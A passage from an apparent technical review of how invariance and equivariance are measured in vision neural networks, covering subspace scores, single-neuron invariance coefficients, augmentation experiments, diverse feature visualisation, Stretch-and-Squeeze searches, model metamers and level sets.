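Every measure so far examines one neuron at a time and then averages the results. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) argue in *SEIS* that this treats neurons as independent, whereas networks spread geometric information over many neurons. A single neuron's response may drop sharply when an image is rotated, even though the layer still contains all the information the next layer needs.

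Take two specialised neurons, one for upright noses and one for upside-down noses, each of which outputs 8 for its own kind and 0 for the other. Turning the image upside down changes the pair from (8, 0) to (0, 8), and a simple rule describes the change exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair is equivariant and has lost no information. But the two neurons' average invariance score would be just as low if both had stopped responding.

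*Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) measures the equivariance and invariance of whole layers. As Quiroga and colleagues describe the method, it searches for a matrix for each layer of a trained network that turns the layer's activations for the original images into its activations for the transformed ones. The search adjusts the matrix to reduce the network's error. If a good matrix exists, the layer is equivariant. If that matrix is also close to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the layer is invariant too, so the matrix's distance from the identity serves as a measure of invariance.

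This approach can detect the swap in the example, which no score for single neurons can. However, researchers must choose the form of the map in advance and run a new search for every layer and transformation. If the search finds no good matrix, the layer may have lost the information, or the true relation may have a form the researchers didn't allow.

### Subspace scores

Lin and colleagues aim to separate equivariance from invariance without specifying the transformation. For a layer with c channels of h by w positions and a batch of b images, they build a table with one row for each of the h × w positions and one column for each of the b × c feature maps. They build a second table in the same way from transformed copies of the images. They then apply a singular value decomposition to each table to find the main patterns of variation across positions, and keep enough patterns to account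 for 99 percent of the variance.

The next step is canonical correlation analysis. It looks for a weighted sum of the original activations and a weighted sum of the transformed ones that correlate as strongly as possible, then for the next-best pair, and so on up to r pairs. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and wᵢ and vᵢ are its two sets of weights, the scores are

$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \rho_i\,\left|\cos(w_i, v_i)\right|.$$

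The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the transformation swaps the two positions in a feature map. Position 1 in the original correlates perfectly with position 2 in the transformed map, so ρ is 1. The weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. This pair correctly adds to the equivariance score but not to the invariance score.

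Lin and colleagues validated the invariance and equivariance scores by directly transforming the activations of one convolutional layer, so unlike Quiroga and colleagues, they knew the right answer in advance. Both scores were close to 1 when the activations were unchanged and near zero when they were random. When the activations were shifted, rotated or resized, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance fell sharply.

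The printed formula for invariance has a problem that this validation doesn't resolve. Its weights apply to patterns from the singular value decomposition, not to positions, and the original and transformed tables have separate patterns. If every feature map shifts by one position, wrapping round at the edge, the patterns shift too. The two sets of weights can then match perfectly, apart from arbitrary signs, although every response has moved. A layer that is only equivariant could therefore score 1 for invariance. Since the score did fall in the validation, the researchers may have converted the weights back to positions before comparing them. The fall could also come from the arbitrary signs, or from the parts of the maps that the transformations pushed out of the frame.

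The method also addresses only part of the objection to single-neuron measures. It combines information across positions but still compares each channel only with itself. If the upright-nose and upside-down-nose neurons in the example belong to different channels of a large layer, the method cannot match them, so the calculation leaves out their sum, which is invariant.

### What the subspace scores found

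Lin and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 and tested them with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5 percent and size changes of up to 10 percent. In an 18-layer ResNet, equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. The deepest layer changed as follows when training included the same kinds of transformation:

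| Deepest layer of ResNet-18 | Without transformed training images | With transformed training images |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariance | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Invariance | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Invariance rose, as it did by Quiroga and colleagues' measure, but equivariance rose too. A network can therefore become more invariant to a transformation while preserving more of the information that the transformation rearranges. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper reports the deepest layer's invariance as 0.34 in one experiment and 0.28 in another, both apparently without transformed training images. This difference is almost half the rise from 0.28 to 0.41.

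The two methods give different results on how invariance changes with depth. In networks trained without rotation, Quiroga and colleagues found that normalised variance increased almost steadily from layer to layer, so the deepest neurons were the least invariant. Much of the difference may come from the transformations. Quiroga and colleagues rotated images through the full circle, which produces upside-down pictures unlike anything in the training set, while Lin and colleagues changed them only slightly. The measures also differ, since a neuron gets a better normalised variance score if its responses distinguish between images, while the subspace score is better when features stay in place. A claim that invariance grows with depth therefore needs to specify both the transformation and the measure.

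Lin and colleagues also scored networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs from ten of its categories. Invariance at the output end was 0.14 for a 101-layer ResNet and 0.28 for EfficientNet-B0, which is also convolutional. A vision transformer's invariance stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 throughout the network. In a separate experiment, they trained the same convolutional layers to label whole images, to outline the objects in them, or to do both. The version trained only to label images had the lowest invariance and equivariance at the end of those layers.

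Lin and colleagues attribute this to global average pooling, which removes any penalty for features that end up in the wrong place. Such a network can therefore have a robust output even when invariance inside it is low. They didn't compare their scores with accuracy on transformed images, so their experiments can't show how often this happens.

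## Training experiments that compare neuron invariance with accuracy

Jang and colleagues (*Neural Computation*, 2023) measured the invariance of single neurons and the accuracy on transformed images in the same networks. They wanted to find out whether robust classifiers rely on invariant neurons or on separate neurons for transformed and ordinary images. They found that a network can be robust on the categories that were transformed in its training images even when its neurons have almost no invariance. Robustness extended to other categories only as the neurons became more invariant.

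### Transforming only some of the categories

Suppose a network learns to recognise 388 people. Its training set contains ordinary photographs of everyone, but blurred photographs of only 50 people. After training, the tester blurs new photographs of everyone. Within-category accuracy is the network's accuracy on the 50 people who had blurred photographs in the training set, and across-category accuracy is its accuracy on the other 338.

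Invariant neurons should raise the second figure because they respond the same way to blurred and sharp images of a face, even if the training set had no blurred photographs of that person.

Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of transformed categories. Each time they raised the number, they kept the categories already chosen and added random new ones, so the results depended less on which categories they picked. They also trained on both groups of categories at once, because a network trained on one group and then the other might have failed simply from forgetting the transformation.

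| Image collection | Contents | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Over 50,000 photographs of 388 people | AlexNet and Inception |
| ImageNet | About 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories | ResNet-18 |

For FaceScrub, they used four kinds of transformation:

- changes of colour, such as conversion to greyscale
- filters, including blur and a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes smooth shading
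- noise, including a version that sets half of the pixels to the lowest or highest value
- geometric changes, namely rotation by 90 or 180 degrees and "thinning", which halves the width of the image and fills the sides with black

Many of these changes are severe. For example, the researchers strengthened the blur until a network trained only on ordinary faces recognised fewer than 10 percent of the blurred ones.

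The ImageNet experiments covered only blur, high-pass filtering and two kinds of noise, because ImageNet photographs already show objects at different sizes, angles and colours. The study's findings about rotation and thinning therefore come entirely from faces. The study also used only one strength of each transformation, so a neuron that scores well for invariance to a 90-degree rotation may not be invariant to a 45-degree one.

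### The invariance coefficient

Jang and colleagues call their graded measure the invariance coefficient. For an image x that activates the neuron, it is

$$I = 1 - \frac{|a(t(x)) - a(x)|}{a(t(x)) + a(x)}.$$

If the activations are 1.0 and 0.5, the coefficient is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. Equal activations give 1, and an activation that falls to zero gives 0. The coefficient depends only on the ratio of the two activations, so 0.2 and 0.1 also give 0.67.

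Middle values are harder to interpret. If a neuron's two activations were unrelated numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coefficient would average 0.61. A neuron that kept 44 percent of its activation on every image would also have a coefficient of 0.61. The chance level depends on how the neuron's activations are distributed, and it is lower for a selective neuron because an unrelated activation would usually be close to zero. A difference between two networks is therefore easier to interpret than either network's coefficient alone.

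### Setting the threshold by ablation

Calculating the coefficient requires a rule for when a neuron counts as active. Goodfellow and colleagues counted a neuron as active for the top one percent of inputs, whereas Jang and colleagues looked for the activity required for classification. They set all activations below a candidate threshold to zero and measured the remaining accuracy. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, where 1 is the maximum activation, and chose the highest one that reduced accuracy by only about 1 percent. This was 0.1 for FaceScrub and 0.05 for ImageNet.

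They also did the reverse, setting all activity above the threshold to zero. Accuracy was very low but still above chance, so weak activity carries some information, though most of it is probably redundant.

With these thresholds, each neuron was active on between 1 and 20 percent of images, and each image activated between 10 and 20 percent of the neurons. Both percentages are computed from the same neuron-image pairs, so their averages are equal. The average neuron is therefore active on at least about 10 percent of images, and a one percent threshold excludes at least nine tenths of the images that activate it.

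In an appendix, Jang and colleagues tested the 2009 threshold. They kept each neuron's activity only on the inputs that activated it most, with cut-offs from 0.5 to 40 percent, and set the rest to zero. They report that a substantial part of the accuracy depended on activity outside the top 1 percent, and that even a 20 percent cut-off removed neurons that contributed significantly to accuracy.

The finding for 20 percent is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If no neuron is active on more than 20 percent of images, a neuron's top 20 percent contains everything above the threshold of 0.1, and removing the rest should barely reduce accuracy. Perhaps some neurons were active more often than the stated range suggests, or the researchers calculated the percentages differently. The objection to 1 percent doesn't depend on this discrepancy, because for FaceScrub, 0.1 was already the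 highest threshold that kept the loss of accuracy small, and the average neuron's top 1 percent begins well above it.

This ablation evidence shows that the 2009 test leaves out useful activity, but not that its invariance results are wrong. A neuron might tolerate blur equally well on its strongest inputs and on moderate ones. Jang and colleagues did not score the same neurons by both methods, which would be necessary to check.

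### Robustness without invariant neurons

Networks trained with one transformation generally became robust to that transformation but not to others. However, all the networks tolerated colour changes to some degree, and training on blur slightly improved robustness to noise.

When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, within-category accuracy was close to 100 percent. Across-category accuracy was low, and the neurons had almost no invariance. Jang and colleagues suggest that the network used the transformation itself as a clue. If only one of the 388 people ever appears blurred, the blur alone identifies that person. In general, if k people appear blurred, the blur provides

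$$\log_2 \frac{388}{k} \text{ bits}$$

of information about who is in the picture. This is 8.6 bits for one person, 2 bits for 97 people and nothing for all 388.

The errors fit this explanation. The network mostly mistook transformed pictures from the other categories for categories it had seen transformed. Within-category accuracy also fell as the number of transformed categories rose and the clue became weaker.

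Jang and colleagues argue that invariance can't be the source of the robustness in these networks, because the robustness doesn't extend to other categories. This inference isn't safe, because a network can have invariant feature detectors and still fail on new categories. Suppose that training includes blurred dogs but no blurred buses. One neuron detects noses, another detects wheels, and both are fully invariant to blur. A third detects blur. The final layer uses the nose neuron's activation as the score for "dog" and calculates the score for "bus" as the wheel neuron's activation minus twice the blur neuron's:

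| Image | Nose neuron | Wheel neuron | Blur neuron | Dog score | Bus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Blurred dog | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Sharp bus | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blurred bus, absent from training | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The network correctly classifies every kind of image in its training set but labels the blurred bus a dog. Training encourages this because no blurred training image is labeled "bus". Low across-category accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the object detectors lack invariance. The direct measurements of the neurons are better evidence, and they showed almost no invariance.

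Even so, a network that recognises one person by the blur is a poor model of ordinary training, in which every category appears transformed and the transformation doesn't help to identify any of them. Networks trained on rotated pictures of all 388 people are more relevant. They were robust to rotation, but their neurons became much less invariant to rotation than neurons in other networks became to blur.

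### How invariance grew with the number of categories

Invariance in the penultimate layer and across-category accuracy both rose as training included transformed images from more categories. For colour, a few transformed categories were enough to give high across-category accuracy. Blur and the other filters needed more categories. Noise gave results similar to those for the filters on ImageNet but worse results on FaceScrub, where it also reduced within-category accuracy. Geometric changes gave the least benefit, and for rotations, across-category accuracy rose by only a few percent.

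Neuron invariance followed a similar order, with much larger gains for blur and high-pass filtering than for rotation and thinning. Jang and colleagues suggest that geometric changes are harder because they rearrange the parts of an object. Turning a face upside down, for example, moves the mouth above the eyes, whereas a blur changes each small region separately. But Jang and colleagues did not match the transformations for size, and rotations by 90 and 180 degrees are large, so smaller rotations might have produced more invariance.

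On FaceScrub, across-category accuracy for filters and noise rose in proportion to the number of transformed categories, but on ImageNet it rose much more slowly. Faces all have the same parts in the same arrangement, so a detector that learns to tolerate blur on one face is also useful for other faces. ImageNet categories share fewer parts, so a detector for dogs' noses, for example, is little help in recognizing buses.

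The same neurons were almost equally invariant for categories that appeared transformed in training and for categories that did not, except when very few categories appeared transformed. This suggests that the neurons detect features common to both groups. If the network had learned a separate solution for each category, the neurons should have been less invariant for the categories that did not appear transformed.

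Invariance also increased from layer to layer. Inception showed the same overall pattern on FaceScrub as AlexNet but had more invariant neurons, so the amount of invariance depends partly on the architecture.

### Specialised neurons

To find out what the less invariant neurons were doing, Jang and colleagues removed the absolute value from their formula:

$$\text{specialisation} = \frac{a(t(x)) - a(x)}{a(t(x)) + a(x)}.$$

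A neuron that responds only to transformed images scores 1, and one that responds only to ordinary images scores −1. A score near 0 is ambiguous, because positive and negative values can cancel when the tester averages over images:

| Activations on original and transformed image | Average invariance coefficient | Average specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 for every image | 1 | 0 |
| 8 and 0 for every image | 0 | −1 |
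| 0 and 8 for every image | 0 | 1 |
| 8 and 0 for half the images, 0 and 8 for the rest | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in the last row responds to different images before and after the transformation, so it isn't invariant, even though it has no overall preference for original or transformed images.

For rotation, the neurons' scores ranged widely, from neurons that preferred rotated faces to neurons that preferred upright ones. This supports the idea that a robust network can divide the work between specialised neurons, but the evidence is limited. The specialisation scores come from networks trained with the transformation on all 388 people or on none, not from those trained with only a few transformed categories, whose robustness most needs another explanation. Jang and colleagues also did not test whether silencing the neurons that prefer rotated faces would lower accuracy only on rotated faces.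 They describe the mechanism as only partly understood.

### Whether invariance causes the robustness

Jang and colleagues conclude that invariance contributes to robustness when images from many categories are transformed during training. For each transformation, the networks with more invariant neurons also had higher across-category accuracy. However, the networks also differed in how many categories were transformed in their training, and this number could have affected invariance and accuracy separately. Transforming another category adds more transformed training images and makes the transformation a weaker clue to the category. Either change could raise across-category accuracy even if invariant neurons did not contribute.

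Comparing different transformations partly avoids this problem. With the same number of transformed categories, the filters produced more invariance and higher across-category accuracy than the rotations. But large rotations may be harder to learn, which would lower both.

The choice of layer also makes a correlation between invariance and robustness likely. Identical activations in the penultimate layer guarantee an identical prediction, and nearly identical activations usually lead to the same prediction too. It is less clear whether invariance in earlier layers contributes to robustness, and this correlation doesn't test that.

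### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

In *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with changes of viewpoint. They trained networks to identify both an object's category and the direction it is seen from, but left some combinations out of training. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird from the front and other cars from behind, but never a Thunderbird from behind.

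Networks recognised the missing combinations better when training included more of the other combinations, even when the total number of training images stayed the same. The benefit must therefore come from the variety of the images rather than their number, which helps address one of the doubts about Jang and colleagues' experiment.

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), the preprint of the same study, explains how the researchers measured the neurons. They put each neuron's average activations in a grid of categories and viewpoints. In this made-up example, the neuron prefers the Thunderbird:

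| | Front | Side | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Thunderbird | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Another car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The selectivity score is high if the neuron responds much more to its preferred category than to the others. The invariance score depends on the range of its responses to that category across viewpoints, which here is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A neuron like this would help the network recognise a Thunderbird from a new direction. To identify viewpoints, the network instead needs a neuron that responds to rear views of any car.

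The range is a stricter measure than Jang and colleagues' average, because a weak response to one viewpoint is enough to lower the score. But each cell of the grid is an average over many images, so it can hide large differences between pictures of the same car from the same direction.

Madan and colleagues found that neurons that were both selective and invariant helped networks generalise to missing combinations. They call this property "specialisation", but Jang and colleagues use the word to mean almost the reverse. For Madan and colleagues, a specialised category neuron responds to its category from every viewpoint. For Jang and colleagues, a specialised neuron responds to only the transformed images or only the ordinary ones.

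They also found that two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did better than a single shared network on combinations missing from training. Sharing a network helped on combinations included in training. The difference may arise because a shared network must preserve viewpoint information for one task and ignore it for the other. Good accuracy on familiar combinations is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has neurons that will work on new ones.

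Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, tested whether several architectures, including transformers, could recognise objects in new orientations. The networks did better when training included more familiar objects, but only if the new orientation was an in-plane rotation of one already seen. They attribute this, with supporting data, to neurons that respond to features common to familiar and unfamiliar objects.

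Like Jang and colleagues, they found that more categories help, but their results for rotation in the plane are more encouraging. This may be because a network learns more about rotation from objects shown in many orientations than from faces turned by one fixed angle. Xavier Boix is an author of all three studies, so they aren't independent replications. No other group appears to have repeated Jang and colleagues' measurements of single neurons.

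### Training for invariance directly

A stronger test of causation would change the invariance of the neurons without changing the training images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ran this kind of test on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between categories. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, while increasing selectivity lowered accuracy. This experiment shows that making neurons more selective doesn't make a network more accurate, even though selective neurons are common in accurate networks, and the same could be true of invariance.

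Hernández-García and colleagues (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, added a similar term for invariance. Data augmentation is the usual practice of altering training images at random, for example by shifting them or changing their brightness. For each layer, their term compares two average distances between sets of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{\text{distance between altered versions of one image}}{\text{distance between images in general}}.$$

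A low value means high invariance. Like Quiroga and colleagues' normalised variance, this ratio accounts for how much the activations differ between images, but it treats the layer as a whole.

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation but without the extra invariance term, no layer was more invariant than the raw pixels, and the invariance loss kept rising as the network learned to classify. When the term was added, the invariance loss rose during the first passes through the data and then fell, and invariance increased with depth.

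Yet accuracy hardly changed, at 91.5 percent without the term and 92.2 percent with it. This difference of 70 images in a test set of 10,000 could be due to chance differences between training runs. The figures appear to be for ordinary test images, so they show that invariance did not reduce accuracy on those images, but not whether it made the network more robust. Completing the causal test would require adding the term in Jang and colleagues' design and measuring across-category accuracy with the number of transformed categories held constant.

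Jang and colleagues found that training on transformed images always increased invariance, compared with a network trained without them. Hernández-García and colleagues instead compared a network's layers with its input, and found that augmentation left the layers no more invariant than the pixels. Both findings could hold, because augmentation could make a network more invariant than it would otherwise be and still leave it less invariant than the pixels. The transformations also differ, since ordinary augmentation changes an image far less than turning it upside down.

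### When augmentation produces invariant neurons

Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed mathematically what augmentation does. They studied linear networks, which have no activation functions, so all the layers together amount to a single matrix W. If a matrix R carries out the transformation, the network's output is invariant when

$$W(\mathbf{I} - R) = 0,$$

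where **I** is the identity matrix. Take an image with two pixels and a transformation that swaps them. For a network with one output, W = (w₁, w₂), and the condition becomes

$$(w_1, w_2)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (w_1 - w_2,\ w_2 - w_1) = (0, 0).$$

The two weights must therefore be equal.

Duan and Montúfar compared three ways to make a network's output invariant to transformations of its input. These were training on every transformed copy of each example (full augmentation), adding a penalty for outputs that change, and designing the network so that its output can't change. For networks trained to minimise squared error, they proved that full augmentation and the built-in design have the same best solution, and that the penalty method approaches it as the penalty grows without limit. Augmentation also creates no local optimum where training could settle on a worse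 solution.

These results concern the output of the whole network, which can be invariant even if its hidden neurons aren't. As with the neurons for sharp and blurred noses, the two-pixel network could have two hidden neurons that each copy one pixel, and only their sum would be invariant. If the network has only one hidden neuron, with activation b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and its output depends on that neuron, the output is invariant only if b₁ = b₂, which makes the neuron invariant too.

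A network with spare neurons can therefore produce the same output with or without invariant neurons, but if a layer is narrow enough, its neurons must be invariant to produce that output. Real classifiers are not linear, and their hidden layers are usually wide. This analysis gives no reason to expect that augmentation always makes their single neurons invariant.

Invariance learned from augmentation also may not extend to new data. Duan and Montúfar cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues (2023) in which this invariance deteriorated quickly once the test data drifted from the training data. Networks trained with an explicit penalty stayed close to invariant even under substantial drift.

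## Searching for the images that keep a neuron active

Every test so far can only detect invariance to transformations the experimenter chose, such as rotation or blur. Researchers can also have a computer search for images that differ as much as possible but still keep the neuron's activation high.

### Trading a little activation for variety

A computer can generate an image that strongly activates a neuron by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Repeating this from new noise is a poor way to find invariance, as Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) show in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* with a model of one of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. The model responds to a small patch of stripes at more than 80 percent of its maximum whatever the stripes' phase, but it responds slightly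 more strongly to one phase. Four of six searches ended at that phase, so anyone looking at the results might mistake the cell for a simple cell.

Cadena and colleagues therefore search for n images together (six in their examples) and maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term is the total activation. In the second, P(x) is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, which steers the search away from meaningless patterns. In the third, d is the distance between two images, and the term grows as the two most similar images in the batch become more different. The numbers α and λ weight the second and third terms.

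Using the difference between the most similar pair works better than using the average difference. For example, four patches with phases of 0, 0, 180 and 180 degrees have the same average difference, 120 degrees, as four with phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270. The smallest difference is 0 degrees in the first set and 90 in the second, so only the minimum is higher for the set spread around the full cycle. With the minimum, the six images for the complex-cell model spread evenly over the phases.

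The distance d compares the two images' activations in the preceding convolutional layer, not their pixels. A change that the preceding layer already ignores does not increase d, so the search finds only the invariance that the neuron adds to that of the preceding layer.

A large λ produces varied images that no longer activate the neuron. For each neuron, the researchers tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest that held the average activation above 90 percent of its maximum. They chose 90 percent by looking at the images. Because the rule applies to the average, one image in six could fall to about 40 percent if the other five stayed near 100.

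### Trained and random weights

Cadena and colleagues ran their main tests on VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier, and examined neurons at single positions rather than whole channels. In one early layer, the variety term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100 while reducing activation by at most 10 percent. All 256 neurons tested in this layer were more invariant than neurons in a network with the same architecture but random weights. This comparison, which the 2009 tests lacked, suggests that the invariance came from training and not just from the network's architecture.

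The multiples are hard to compare between neurons because each is relative to the distance the search reached with λ at zero. A neuron whose images go from 0.1 to 10 apart gains 100-fold, and one whose images go from 5 to 10 apart gains twofold, although both sets end up equally varied. The researchers scaled the random network's distances in the same way, so part of its apparent disadvantage could come from its images already being more varied with λ at zero.

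The images revealed two main kinds of tolerance. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, whatever the lines' position or orientation. Another needed a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, but the circle's size and colours could vary. To measure the first kind, the researchers generated a larger picture in which every crop activated the neuron as strongly as possible. To measure the second, they averaged pairs of the neuron's images pixel by pixel and checked whether the blends still activated it. Neurons that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

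ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet photographs about as accurately as VGG-19, but the images that kept its neurons active were less varied, and its early layers had almost no neurons of the grid type. A classifier can therefore do well on ordinary photographs with almost no early neurons that are invariant to phase. The study did not compare the two networks' accuracy on transformed photographs.

### Searching without gradients

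The method above adjusts pixels using gradients, which requires knowing every weight in the network, so researchers can't apply it directly to a living neuron. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, needs only the activations.

The search begins with a reference image that strongly activates the target neuron. A pretrained generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images, starting with 50 random lists. Each image gets two scores. The "stretch" score is its distance from the reference, either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. The "squeeze" score is the difference between the target neuron's activations for the two images, which should be small. The search ranks an image below any other that does at least as well on both scores and better on one. It breaks the remaining ties in favour of the image with the smaller squeeze score. It then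 uses the best 30 percent to generate the next 50 lists, and repeats the process for up to 500 rounds.

The main experiments targeted 77 neurons in the final layer of ResNet50, each of which gives the score for one category, such as "cup". Their results are therefore more about the classifier's output than its feature detectors, although the researchers also ran the search on 50 neurons in each of two hidden layers.

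In an adversarially trained ResNet50, whose training images included small changes designed to cause errors, the search for large pixel changes produced images that were on average 271 units from the reference and lowered the activation by 34 percent. For comparison, an all-black image and an all-white one would be 388 units apart, and two photographs from the same ImageNet category are about 143 apart. When the researchers instead searched for images that stayed close to the reference but lowered the activation, images only 72 units away pushed it below zero, so distance from the reference is a poor predictor of whether the neuron will still respond.

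A 34 percent loss is much more than the 10 percent that Cadena and colleagues allowed. Still, most of the images activated the neuron more strongly than 99.9 percent of photographs did, so they would easily pass the one percent threshold of a top-activation test.

The images found by the search were further from the reference in pixel distance than rotated, shifted or resized copies, and they lowered the activation less than the most extreme copies did. However, pixel distance tends to be larger for changes in brightness, which can alter every pixel, than for shifts, which leave most of a plain background unchanged.

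The kind of change depended on where the search maximised the difference:

| Where the images had to differ | Main changes found |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness and contrast |
| A middle layer | Texture and colour |
| A late layer | Viewpoint, or several objects instead of one |

These descriptions come from looking at the images. For a more objective check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an image's pixels which of the three searches had produced it. The classifier was almost always right for the standard ResNet50 and right more than 80 percent of the time for the adversarially trained one, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. This confirms that the three sets differ, but it doesn't confirm that "texture" or "viewpoint" is the right name for the difference.

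### Whether people and other networks recognise the images

If a "cup" neuron tolerates the changes that people tolerate, people should still see a cup. The researchers showed images from 12 categories to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each, and also gave them to networks of six other architectures, in standard and adversarially trained versions. This time, the reference images were photographs. The table gives the percentage that the networks classified correctly, where guessing would give 8 percent:

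| Images had to differ in | Standard ResNet50's images, judged by standard networks | The same images, judged by adversarially trained networks | Adversarially trained ResNet50's images, judged by standard networks | The same images, judged by adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 40 | 22 | 84 | 94 |
| A middle layer | 48 | 26 | 72 | 86 |
| A late layer | 78 | 64 | 72 | 89 |

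People also recognised the adversarially trained network's images more often overall. Their accuracy on these images fell as the search moved to deeper layers, whereas their accuracy on the standard network's images was highest at the late layer. Adversarial training therefore made images with the tolerated pixel changes much easier to recognise, but its advantage over standard networks shrank with depth and had disappeared by the late layer.

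Part of the standard network's improvement with depth may come from the search. In the experiments on 77 neurons, 87 percent of its pixel searches ran out of rounds before reaching their target activation, compared with 6 percent of its late-layer searches. Stopping early may itself make the images harder to recognise. Unfinished searches can't explain the adversarially trained network's results, because its searches also finished more often at the late layer, where people recognised its images least.

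The decline with depth may also depend on the type of adversarial training. The network in the table was trained against image changes limited in total size. For another network, trained against changes limited at each pixel, recognition by similarly trained networks stayed near its highest level or rose with depth.

### Matching a whole layer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for image changes that barely alter the activations of an entire layer. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations throughout one stage of a network as a photograph did. Each neuron in that stage is therefore almost perfectly invariant to the change from the photograph to the resulting image, which they call a model metamer. Every later stage receives nearly the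 same input for both images, so the network gives them the same label.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy fell as the matched stage got deeper and was near chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Adversarial training made metamers from late stages much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training on random changes of the same size didn't help in the same way.

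A network's resistance to adversarial images did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant. The one that smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers than the one whose first block imitated the visual cortex. This shows that two networks can perform equally well on a difficult set of images even if one is invariant to changes that make images unrecognisable to people.

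Metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze seem to disagree about late layers. For a late layer of the standard ResNet50, the judging networks of the standard type recognised only 31 percent of metamers, compared with 78 percent of Stretch-and-Squeeze images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* attributes such differences to metamers staying close to the reference while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far away as it can. But the paper's own measurements show that these metamers were not close. Their average distance from the reference in that layer was 357, against 385 for two photographs of the same category. The attempt to match the activations had apparently failed in this case, so the comparison says little about what the layer tolerates. (Feather and colleagues checked that their own metamers matched.)

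Stretch-and-Squeeze also has an advantage because its generator was trained on naturalistic images and tends to produce recognisable ones, whereas metamers start from noise. When Feather and colleagues also required the images to be smooth, the metamers of a standard AlexNet became easier to recognise, though not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network. Recognisability therefore depends on the search method as well as on the network.

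### Invariance as a level set

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, treat a neuron's activation as a landscape, with each possible image as a location and the activation as its height. The images that give the same activation c form a level set, like a contour line on a map:

$$\Omega_c = \{x : a(x) = c\}.$$

A neuron is invariant to any change that keeps the image within one level set. Suppose a neuron adds the values of two pixels. The images (4, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 5) all give an activation of 6, so the neuron is invariant to changes between them, even though it is only a simple filter. In general, if images can vary in d independent ways, a level set has d − 1 dimensions. Almost any neuron is therefore invariant to a vast number of changes, so finding some isn't surprising, and the important question is which changes they are.

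Wang and Ponce recorded from three visual areas in monkeys while showing generated images arranged around each recording site's preferred one. For one neuron, the images that gave 80 percent of the maximum response formed a loop, along which a round object changed through the colours of the rainbow. Most of the other changes they looked at had no obvious name. They suggest that named transformations such as rotation may be a small fraction of those that a neuron tolerates, but they didn't measure the fraction.

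They also studied 60 neurons in each of six layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50. For each neuron, they searched for images that produced a fixed activation, starting either from a peak and moving outwards or from random points. In one middle layer, the searches from random points found images about 1.5 times as far from the peak as the searches that started there, and the ratio was larger in the deepest layers. They conclude that a neuron's landscape has several separate peaks. This assumes that a search starting at a peak can reach everything connected to it, but a search that got stuck would give the same result.

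If they are right, two images that both activate a neuron may lie on separate peaks, with low activation between them. For example, if a neuron responds to noses and wheels, a search would return one image of each. Calling the neuron invariant to turning a nose into a wheel would be misleading, since it might not respond to anything in between.

### Learning a continuous family

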